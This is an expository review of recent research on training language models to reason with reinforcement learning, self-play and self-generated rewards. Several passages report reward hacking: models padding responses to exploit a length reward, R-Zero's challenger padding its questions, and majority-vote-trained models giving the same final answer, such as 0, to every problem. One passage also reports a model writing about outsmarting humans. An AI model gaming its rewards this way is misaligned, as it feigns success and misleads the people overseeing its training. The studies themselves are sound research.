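If reinforcement learning only amplifies behaviors a model already has, a model that starts with little self-checking should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found such a case and then intervened on it in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy and received identical PPO training, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

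The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen's base model showed more of all four than Llama's, and even a 70-billion-parameter Llama rarely backtracked.

They then primed the models by training them briefly on example solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples with specified combinations of the behaviours. Llama primed with backtracking matched or exceeded Qwen. Two controls, one with empty reasoning and one with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at 30–35%, so extra tokens alone did not help. Examples whose final answers were all wrong worked as well as correct ones, as long as they contained the behaviours. During reinforcement learning on the full mixture, backtracking and verification became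 more common, while subgoals and working backwards faded.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the models' starting behaviour and the outcome changed with it. It supports both sides of the argument, since rewarding correct answers did select for checking and backtracking, as the argument predicts, but only in models that already did some of each. The result with wrong examples doesn't show that an external check is unnecessary, because every reward in the reinforcement learning stage still depended on the game's arithmetic.

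Self-checking is also unusually easy in Countdown. The problem states the target, so a model can test an attempt with one calculation, as when Qwen wrote "8*35 is 280 which is too high". The counting problem gives no total to compare with, and a model that counts 15 twice may well do so again when it checks. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments like "too high" and tried one combination after another until something worked, so counting the comments at that stage would have understated how much checking it did.

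### Rewarding exploration

Two other groups did not want to leave the behaviour to chance. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, added a reward for exploration to the reward for correct answers. For a question q and a response o, their method gives

R(q, o) = α · [1 if o is correct, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · R_ex(q, o)

with α set to 0.8. R_ex ignores correctness. In the simpler version it is −C/|o|, where |o| is the number of tokens and C is a constant, so longer responses lose less. In the other version, GPT-4o grades the response for creativity and effort.

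The method is called Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play, but there is no opponent, and no second role sets tasks or gives feedback. The "play" is the model's generation of new reasoning that it then learns from. The name alludes to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. In this looser sense, nearly any reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts is self-play. (Systems in which a model sets its own problems followed in May 2025.)

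Ye and colleagues first rewarded only correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not start writing longer solutions or exploring alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses in mathematics, but not in code. When the team added the length reward, every model produced some backtracking and verification. The comparison is not clear-cut, because the team measured search by response length, which the added reward directly encourages. The evidence for backtracking and verification is a set of example solutions. The runs without the length reward are still a useful check on DeepSeek's result, since they show that the behaviour that emerges depends on the model and the subject.

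The models also learned to exploit the length reward by repeating themselves. If C is 100, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the same answer padded to 1,000 tokens earns 0.78. Checking against the answer key strongly rewards correctness but doesn't discourage padding, so the team added GPT-4o as a judge, which is at least a different model from the one in training. Ye and colleagues suggest that a frontier model could act as its own judge, but that would leave that fifth of the reward under the model's influence.

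The accuracy results don't show whether rewarding exploration helped, because they include no run with that reward switched off. Training Llama to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 50.6% to 70.2%, and reinforcement learning with the judge's reward then raised it to 73.4%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct skipped the imitation step, and reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 23.3%, or from four problems to seven.

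### ReMA: one agent plans, another solves

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReMA*, gave the two levels of Nelson and Narens's account to two separate agents. A meta-thinking agent, π_h, reads the problem x and writes instructions m. A reasoning agent, π_l, reads both and writes the solution y, so the probability of a complete attempt is

π_h(m | x) · π_l(y | x, m)

In the main experiments, the agents are two copies of the same model. Each has its own reward, R_h(m, y, y\*) or R_l(m, y, y\*), where y\* is the known answer. Both rewards are based on whether the final solution is correct, with additional terms such as a penalty for invalid formatting. The researchers freeze one agent while they update the other, then swap, so that neither agent is learning to work with a partner that is changing at the same time.

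The accuracy reward therefore depends on the team's final answer, not on the quality of the instructions. A sensible plan gets no accuracy reward if the reasoning agent makes an arithmetic mistake, and a useless plan gets the full accuracy reward if the reasoning agent ignores it and answers correctly. Better plans should still get more reward on average over many attempts. In this single-turn version, though, the meta-thinking agent finishes writing before the solution exists, so it can plan but can't do the other half of metacognition, which is monitoring the solution for errors.

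The table gives scores in percent. The mathematics scores are averages over seven tests. The judging scores are averages over two tests in which the model decides which of two responses is better.

| Model and task | Prompted only | Ordinary RL | RL, one agent plans then solves | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 20.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 35.9 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
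| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 50.2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judging | 60.4 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging | 68.5 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 70.2 |

ReMA has the best average in four of the five rows and trails both trained baselines in the last. The margins are small and depend partly on tests with few problems. Qwen's gain of 2.9 points in mathematics comes entirely from AIME 2024, where correct answers rose from two to six, and from a 40-problem test, where they rose from 19 to 23. Its combined score on the other five tests fell. ReMA also uses two sets of trained weights, while the baselines use one.

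Small models had trouble with the meta-thinking role. In one experiment, the agent had to choose between breaking the problem into parts, rewriting it, and an EMPTY action that passed it on unchanged. With 8-billion-parameter models, the agent learned to choose based on the problem's difficulty, but with 1-billion-parameter models it soon learned to choose EMPTY nearly every time, because the other two actions risked a formatting penalty.

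A multi-turn version lets the agents alternate, so the meta-thinking agent can react to partial work. It needed about 800 examples prepared with GPT-4o to get started. Both roles share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. GRPO limits how much the probability of each token can change in an update, but Wan and colleagues averaged the change over a whole turn and limited the average. Training with this turn-level limit was faster on a small training set.

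Accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and scores on the seven tests rose by about five points on average. But the outcome depended heavily on how many turns the model was allowed and how long each could be. Under some settings the model filled a turn with repetition, and under others it produced empty responses after a few turns. Wan and colleagues connect this to similar failures in other multi-turn systems, where a single score at the end gives little information about which turn mattered.

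### Do reflective passages change the answer?

By late 2025, researchers had begun testing what reflective passages do, as well as whether models write them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a candidate answer appeared. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

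Yet models learned more from reflective examples. Kang and colleagues made six versions of a set of solutions, cutting them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two models on equal amounts of text from each version. The models trained on the most reflective version scored about four points higher than those trained on the least reflective. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from reflection afterwards. They suspect the first answers improved because reflective solutions show several routes to the same answer.

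These figures exclude any checking before the first candidate answer, where most backtracking in a game like Countdown would occur. *Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a similar distinction between uses of "wait" before and after the model's probability for its answer jumps. Before the jump, the model tends to use "wait" to rethink or extend its argument, and afterwards mostly to double-check or restate.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested the role of these words more directly in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They blocked two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from writing "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and about thirty other words. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 38.7% to 41.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on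 AIME 2024. Both models could still check their work using other words, so the experiment tests the effect of the blocked words more than the effect of reflection. The blocked words also included "I", "we" and "let", and a limit of 4,096 tokens may have favoured any change that shortened the reasoning.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) goes beyond particular words and estimates how much each step of a solution affects the final answer. Only a small subset of steps affected it, and these were often interleaved with steps that did not. The method is approximate and can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

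### Spontaneous and prompted reconsideration

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and also trained the smallest Qwen model on cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle. They then searched more than a million solutions from different stages of training for places where the model switched strategies. These switches appeared in about 6% of solutions and did not become more useful as training went on.

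For the smallest model, solutions with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for those without. This gap exaggerates the effect of shifts, because more than four fifths of them came from the sliding-block puzzle, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. When the problem and the randomness of sampling were held fixed, accuracy was about eight percentage points lower with a shift. Even then, shifts may be a result of an attempt going wrong rather than the cause.

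d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also told the small model to reconsider after it had answered. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. This looks like the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found in 2023, but the arithmetic is compatible. The second pass fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. It helped because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 50% would have gained nothing. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found just as much variation between individual questions. Forcing a model to continue after "Wait" sometimes raised its success rate from under 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, and sometimes lowered it.

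Two later papers suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to change its answer after reflecting. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) compares models trained to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. On three-digit by six-digit problems, a model trained to imitate reflective solutions scored 49%, and one trained by reinforcement learning scored 90%. With nine-digit numbers, the scores were 0% and 34%. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) found that, on video questions, rewarding the final answer changed the effect of reflection from negative to positive.

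First answers in the video experiments did not improve, and the paper gives a reason. Let a be the accuracy of first answers, ρ the share of wrong ones that reflection repairs, and δ the share of right ones that it breaks. Then

final accuracy = a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ

and each extra point of first-answer accuracy adds only 1 − ρ − δ points to the final score. At the rates d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's figures imply, that is about 0.54. The better a model gets at repairing its errors, the less it gains from avoiding them.

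Base models already do some self-checking, so the evidence is against the claim that a reward for correct answers creates it from nothing. It is better supported that such a reward can strengthen useful self-checking, at least in a model that already has the habit and can recognize an error. But recognizing an error does not always lead a model to correct it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of letters stand for a phrase. The models often noticed a conflict in their reasoning but failed to resolve it, or found a better answer but failed to adopt it.

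## May 2025 onward: one model sets the problems and solves them

Nearly all the training described so far used problems that people had collected. A fixed collection becomes less useful as a model improves, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question that every rollout gets right, and someone then has to write harder questions and their answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model does this work itself, inventing tasks as the proposer and attempting them as the solver. Other groups soon built similar systems, which differ mainly in how they determine whether an answer is right.

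### Absolute Zero: running the program settles the answer

Every task involves a short Python program, an input, and the resulting output. The system hides one of the three, and the solver has to supply it. Suppose the program counts the whole numbers from 1 to n that are divisible by 3 or 5, and the input is 100.

- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 47.
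- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Both 100 and 101 are correct.
- In an induction task, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that reproduces them.

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks, along with an instruction to make something different. For deduction and abduction it writes a program and an input. For induction it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
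2. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the task.
4. Python checks each attempt. For induction, the solver's program also has to work on examples that the solver hasn't seen.
5. An update trains the model in both roles at once.

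Zhao and colleagues started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own task, because Python computes it. A model that forgets the overlap may expect the counting program to return 53, but Python returns 47, so the solver gets no credit for 53. Running the program is an external check as reliable as an answer key, although the model chooses which questions it applies to.

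### What each role earns

The solver's reward is 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

(A formatting rule adjusts both rewards. A badly formatted response gets −1, and a wrong but well-formatted answer gets −0.5 instead of 0.)

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task and none succeeds, the proposer earns 0, since the task may be too hard to learn from. The proposer earns 0.75 if two attempts succeed and 0.25 if six do. It also earns 0 if all eight succeed, because the solver has nothing left to learn from the task.

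Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the best possible result for the proposer is a single success in eight attempts, which earns 0.875. Chance softens the preference for very hard tasks, because a task that the solver rarely gets right will often produce no successes at all. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is

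(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

which is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 6%. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the tasks become.

The same weights play both roles, but training credits each rollout only with its own role's reward, as SCoRe did with its two attempts. The solver is therefore not rewarded for failing on purpose, even though its failures can raise the proposer's reward.

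### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written coding and mathematics problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. All the practice was in code, but the model's mathematics score rose more (from 23.9 to 39.1) than its coding score (from 56.6 to 61.6). Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter coder models.

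Self-play raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model's score from 39.8 to 46.8. That is a large gain, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 46.7, so self-play may mostly have brought out abilities that ordinary training also brings out.

Rewarding the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer, the average was 45.4, so 5.6 of the 7.0 points came without training the model to pose better tasks. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more, since the average was 43.8 with a fixed prompt instead.

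Python checks the answers but not the reasoning behind them. While working on a task, a Llama model trained this way wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such training still needs human oversight.

### R-Zero: a majority vote settles the answer

Most questions do not come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to mathematics problems written in words. It used two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trained them separately. Nothing outside the two models provides answers, so the solver answers each question ten times, and training treats its most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct.

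If p̂ is the share of the solver's answers that match the pseudo-label, the challenger earns

r = max(0, 1 − 2·|p̂ − ½| − repetition penalty)

The penalty grows with the number of similarly worded questions in the batch. Without it, the reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. With eight answers, the reward would be 0.5 for either two or six matches, whereas Absolute Zero gives 0.75 for two successes and 0.25 for six.

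The researchers update the challenger while the solver stays frozen, then have the challenger write 8,000 questions. They keep the questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. The solver then trains on these questions with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label, and the cycle repeats.

The aim is to find questions that the solver gets right about half the time, but p̂ measures how consistent the solver's answers are with one another. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes it this way, which is more exact than Huang and colleagues' term, the solver's "empirical accuracy". If the challenger writes the counting problem and seven of the ten answers are 53, the pseudo-label is 53, the challenger earns 0.6 before any penalty, and the question passes the filter. In training, the solver then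 earns 1 for answering 53 and 0 for 47.

The R-Zero paper checked the pseudo-labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, which it treated as the truth. The pseudo-labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. The solver from the end of the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. The two trends are connected because the challenger is rewarded most for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and a vote is less reliable on those questions.

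Training on such labels still helped for a while. The vote was more accurate than a single attempt, since none of the solvers tested got more than 50.5% of the third-round questions right. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. In the fourth it fell from 49.1 to 46.5. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. (Models trained on majority votes over existing questions can collapse too, as researchers had found earlier that year.)

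Rewarding the challenger mattered more here than rewarding the proposer did in Absolute Zero, at least for the smaller model. With questions from an untrained challenger, the 4-billion-parameter model achieved roughly a third of the gain it achieved with a trained one, and the 8-billion-parameter model achieved roughly two thirds.

Later systems adapted the loop or its reward. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and its proposer supplies an answer with each question. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds disagreement among several solvers to the challenger's reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) concerns agents that use tools to answer questions about images. It criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring only the solver's confusion, because a useful question for such an agent is one that requires a tool.

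### Does the proposer know what the solver can do?

The proposer is rewarded for tasks near the limit of the solver's ability, but it can find them without examining itself, so the reward does not require monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense. The training code measures the limit by running the solver several times on each task, and the update makes the proposer more likely to generate the kinds of task that were rewarded well. A proposer could succeed by learning that programs with nested loops tend to get higher rewards, without estimating how often this solver will get them right.

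Unlike Kadavath and colleagues' model, the proposer also never outputs a prediction that could be compared with the result. A test like their two-model one would compare how well a proposer's tasks suit its own solver with how well they suit an equally capable solver it has never trained with. In R-Zero, even a better fit with its own solver would be hard to call self-knowledge, because the two copies of the model diverge as they train. Absolute Zero is a better candidate for self-knowledge because both roles use the same weights.

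There is also little evidence that targeting problem difficulty more precisely helps. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed Absolute Zero's proposer reward to peak at a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does at 50% agreement. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They suggest that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system.

In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter solver wrote short responses to easy tasks and longer ones to hard tasks after self-play, and it varied the length more than the base model did. This is a possible sign of monitoring, since the model may have become sensitive to difficulty, though easy tasks also need fewer steps.

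Taken as a whole, the loop does have both halves of metacognition, since it measures how well the solver is doing and adjusts what it practises. In both systems, though, the measuring happens in the training code. (Researchers began rewarding explicit predictions about a model's own attempts in October 2025.)

### The Self-Play Critic: planting errors and finding them

A month before Absolute Zero, *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train a model to check reasoning. The method, Self-Play Critic, starts from two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained as a "sneaky generator" and the other as a critic. The generator takes a correct step from a solution, picks one of five common types of error and rewrites the step to contain it. The critic reads the solution up to that point and judges whether the latest step is right.

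In the counting problem, a correct step might be "subtract the six numbers that are in both lists", and the generator might change "six" to "three". If the critic catches the error, it earns +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses the error, it gets −1 and the generator earns +1.

The generator could win by rewriting a correct step as another correct step, since the critic would rightly accept it. To prevent this, the researchers check whether each altered step makes the solution fail. The model that wrote the solution completes it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. Otherwise, the generator gets −1. The critic also trains on correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting every step.

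This makes the success of the completions an external check on the planted errors. The check is strict because it excludes any mistake that the solving model sometimes corrects, so the critic trains only on errors that make the solution fail. The method also uses human judgements. Before the game began, both copies were trained on PRM800K, a collection of solution steps that people had labelled right or wrong, with GPT-4 helping to prepare the examples.

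During training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. On PRM800K it rose from 71.0% to 75.8%, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 71.4%. People had labelled the steps in both tests, so the generator did not determine what counted as an error. Other models also did better at mathematics when they used the critic to abandon bad steps early and try again.

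The contest worked better when the two sides were well matched. The generator began weaker than the critic and was still weaker than the newly trained critic after one round of training. Chen and colleagues therefore had the new generator play against the old critic to produce the second round's data, and the critic trained on that data kept improving.

Detecting errors is closer than inventing tasks to a model monitoring its own reasoning. But the critic was trained on solutions from several families of models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it was learning to check reasoning in general. Training models to find faults in their own work began later, in November 2025.

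### Does self-play teach anything new?

Self-play might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. One way to tell is to compare the trained and base models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training mainly improves consistency, the trained model should score higher when k is small, and the base model should catch up as k grows.

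Chae and colleagues found this pattern in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coder models. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The base models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play does not seem to have made the models lose many solutions they could previously reach.

They also argue formally that a model trained this way cannot learn solutions that the base model gives zero probability, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too rare to appear during training. Consistency is still useful, since a user normally sees one answer. But the result gives little support to the hope, common in papers on the subject, that self-play could lead to superhuman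 reasoning.

Chae and colleagues also used 800 tasks from different stages of training to confirm that Absolute Zero's tasks got harder. At the same time, the model's entropy fell, meaning it spread its probability over fewer possible next words. Entropy fell more slowly when the proposer was frozen. Less varied output leaves a proposer with fewer kinds of task to try, and this turned out to be a serious problem in R-Zero.

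### Longer questions and a few human examples

Four months after R-Zero, members of the same team at the Chinese company Tencent published a diagnosis of why it stops improving. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to concept drift, in which the loop reinforces the model's own mistakes and biases, and diversity collapse, in which the challenger keeps returning to familiar questions.

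Yu and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting the different two-word sequences in them. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered only because the questions had become extremely long. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to length rather than to deeper reasoning.

They consider this reward hacking. Under R-Zero's formula, padding a question with story text would raise its reward without making the mathematics harder. The padded question has fewer phrases in common with other questions, which lowers the repetition penalty. If the extra text also confuses the solver, its answers agree less often, and an easy question moves from near-total agreement towards 50%, where the reward is highest.

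The proposed remedy, R-Few, uses a few labelled examples from outside. The challenger sees zero to five of them each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of these examples and the challenger's questions, chosen from the middle of the difficulty range. With R-Few, question length and variety stayed stable, and performance levelled off later and at a higher score.

The examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. With 5% of it, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 56.7 on nine tests, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for an earlier model trained on the whole collection. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.7, well short of the 54.3 from training on the whole collection. Because the solver also trains directly on the examples, we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain comes from better questions.

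### DiagEvo: practising recurring mistakes

The feedback to R-Zero's challenger shows that a question split the solver's answers, but not why. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagEvo, a method that collects the reasons and uses them to write new questions. A separate model, the diagnostician, compares a failed attempt with one that reached the pseudo-label, finds the earliest step where they differ, and describes the cause in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the details of the problem.

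One question was to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts found x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked these values against the requirement that x be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller one. The diagnostician recorded the cause as a failure to check solutions against the original conditions. The challenger then wrote new questions that required such a check. An earlier version of the solver, asked to add up the solutions of √(x + 6) = x, had accepted both 3 and −2. A later version tested −2 in the original equation and rejected it.

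The memory counts how often each cause recurs, and the challenger targets frequent causes more. It still writes some questions freely, with probability

ε = 1 / (1 + F_t / (k·F_1))

where F_1 is the number of failures recorded in the first round, F_t is the current number for causes that are still active, and k is 0.5. If F_t equals F_1, a third of the questions are free. When the solver's answers to questions about a cause agree at least 70% of the time on average, the system marks the cause as mastered and stops targeting it directly, unless the mistake returns.

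DiagEvo also makes the vote stricter. The most common answer must have between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up. With twelve votes, a question can stay if its top two answers get six and three, but not if they get five and four.

Wei and colleagues tested pseudo-labels against human-verified answers. Without the memory or the stricter vote, the labels' accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, the memory raised it to 72%, and adding the stricter vote raised it to 75%. DiagEvo's questions stayed at about 73 words, while without the memory they grew from 46 words to 169. Its mathematics score peaked at 72.3 in round five and fell to 71.4 by round seven. Without the memory, the score peaked at 69.5 in round three and fell to 68.0. DiagEvo therefore delays and reduces the decline but does not prevent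 it.

The table gives average scores on the same nine tests for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The figures come from two papers, but when Wei and colleagues retested the base model and R-Zero, their averages were within 0.1 points of the earlier ones.

| Training | Outside help during training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python runs the programs | 52.8 |
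| R-Zero | None | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 labelled examples | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 labelled examples | 56.7 |
| DiagEvo | A separate 4-billion-parameter diagnostician | 57.4 |

Absolute Zero has the most reliable check on its answers but gains the least. It practises only on code, while these tests cover mathematics and general reasoning. An external check keeps wrong answers from earning rewards, but it doesn't ensure that the model practises the skills being tested.

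DiagEvo comes closest to monitoring one's own errors and acting on them, although a different model does the diagnosing. Its weakness is that it labels an attempt as failed solely for disagreeing with the majority, which can be wrong. If most answers to the counting problem were 53, an attempt that correctly subtracted the overlap would count as a failure, and the memory could record the subtraction as the mistake. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by most of the solver's attempts can pass their filter. They also used 600 labelled questions to choose the settings and decide which version of each model to keep, so they relied on an external check to decide when to stop.

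### J-Zero: training the judge as well

A majority vote works only if answers can match exactly, which rules out essays and advice. Those tasks need a judge to score the responses, and a fixed judge may eventually be unable to tell the solver's good responses from its better ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. The solver's reward is the judge's score, and the challenger's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a repetition penalty like R-Zero's.

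If the judge learned from its own verdicts, it would reinforce its own biases, as the meta-judge did in 2024. J-Zero instead decides in advance which of two responses is better, based on how the models produced them. One rule prefers the solver's response to the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer well. The other prefers a response assembled from the solver's answers to smaller subtasks over one that the solver wrote in a single attempt. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the judge minimizes

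loss = −log σ( J(a) − J(b) )

where J is the judge's raw score and σ is the logistic function.

To test the rules, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8. Its judgments matched the first rule 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became hard for both models. They matched the second rule only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those early labels were probably wrong. Agreement with the second rule passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, which suggests that breaking a task into parts helps only once the solver can handle the parts.

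R-Zero and G-Zero, a related method for open-ended tasks, peaked after two rounds in these experiments. J-Zero was still improving after ten, when the researchers stopped. It raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on tests with checkable answers from 44.9 to 54.4, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero, and its average on open-ended tests from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 12.7.

Progress levelled off after about three rounds when the judge was frozen, which supports training it. But the frozen-judge version still gained 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tests and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones. The judge was an existing reward model, trained to compare responses before self-play began, and R-Zero has no such model. Much of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero may therefore come from the judge's earlier training.

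## May 2025 onward: the model's own verdict as its reward

R-Zero trains its solver on majority votes over questions that another copy of the model invents, so its decline could come from the votes or the questions. An earlier experiment by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) used votes without invented questions. They trained a model on ordinary collections of mathematics problems, ignoring the answer keys and rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote.

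### Agreement as the reward

Their algorithm, Self-Rewarded Training or SRT, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, the training code finds the most common final answer, skipping any solution without a readable one.
3. A solution earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. An update reinforces the solutions that earned 1, and the updated model's votes decide the next round's rewards.

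The self-rewarding models of 2024 graded their own responses in words. SRT instead uses the vote as the model's verdict, with no written judgement.

Suppose eight rollouts on the counting problem end in 53 five times and in 47 three times. The pseudo-label is 53, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Under the GRPO formula, each rollout that ends in 53 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each one that ends in 47 gets −1.29. An answer key would give exactly the opposite numbers, −0.77 and +1.29. (Shafayat and colleagues used a similar method, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others.)

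SRT depends on votes being right often enough for the good updates to outweigh ones like this, and at first they were. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections and tested it on three competitions outside the training data. SRT's best accuracy was about double the base model's with each collection, and with two of them it matched that of training with the answer key, within statistical uncertainty.

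The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. SRT initially improved as fast as labelled training, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while labelled training kept improving slowly. At its peak, SRT reached about 75% of labelled training's final performance. With 16 problems per step, the decline began before the model had seen every problem once.

### One answer for every problem

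When accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped, and the model's outputs suddenly moved far from the base model's. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This strategy is optimal under the reward because if the model answers 0 to everything, its answers always match and every rollout earns 1.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, give an example in which a model reasons correctly but gives the wrong final answer. The problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) in lowest terms. A model trained on majority votes correctly simplified the expression to 109/33 and added the two numbers to get 142, but then gave its final answer as 0. It had learned that giving the same final answer every time earns more reward.

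This collapse doesn't happen when the model trains on few problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. This is probably because the model soon settles on an answer to every problem in a small set. All the rollouts then match the vote, so training stops changing the model. In a large set, there are still problems on which the rollouts disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem removes all of that disagreement at once.

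Majority-vote training is therefore safer when the model is trained on the small set of problems it has to answer. Shafayat and colleagues tried this with the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse, but the gain over taking a majority vote with the model before this training was modest.

### Confidence and entropy as rewards

Other methods from the same period reward the model's certainty directly. Some use entropy, computed from the probability p of each possible next token:

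H = −Σ p log p

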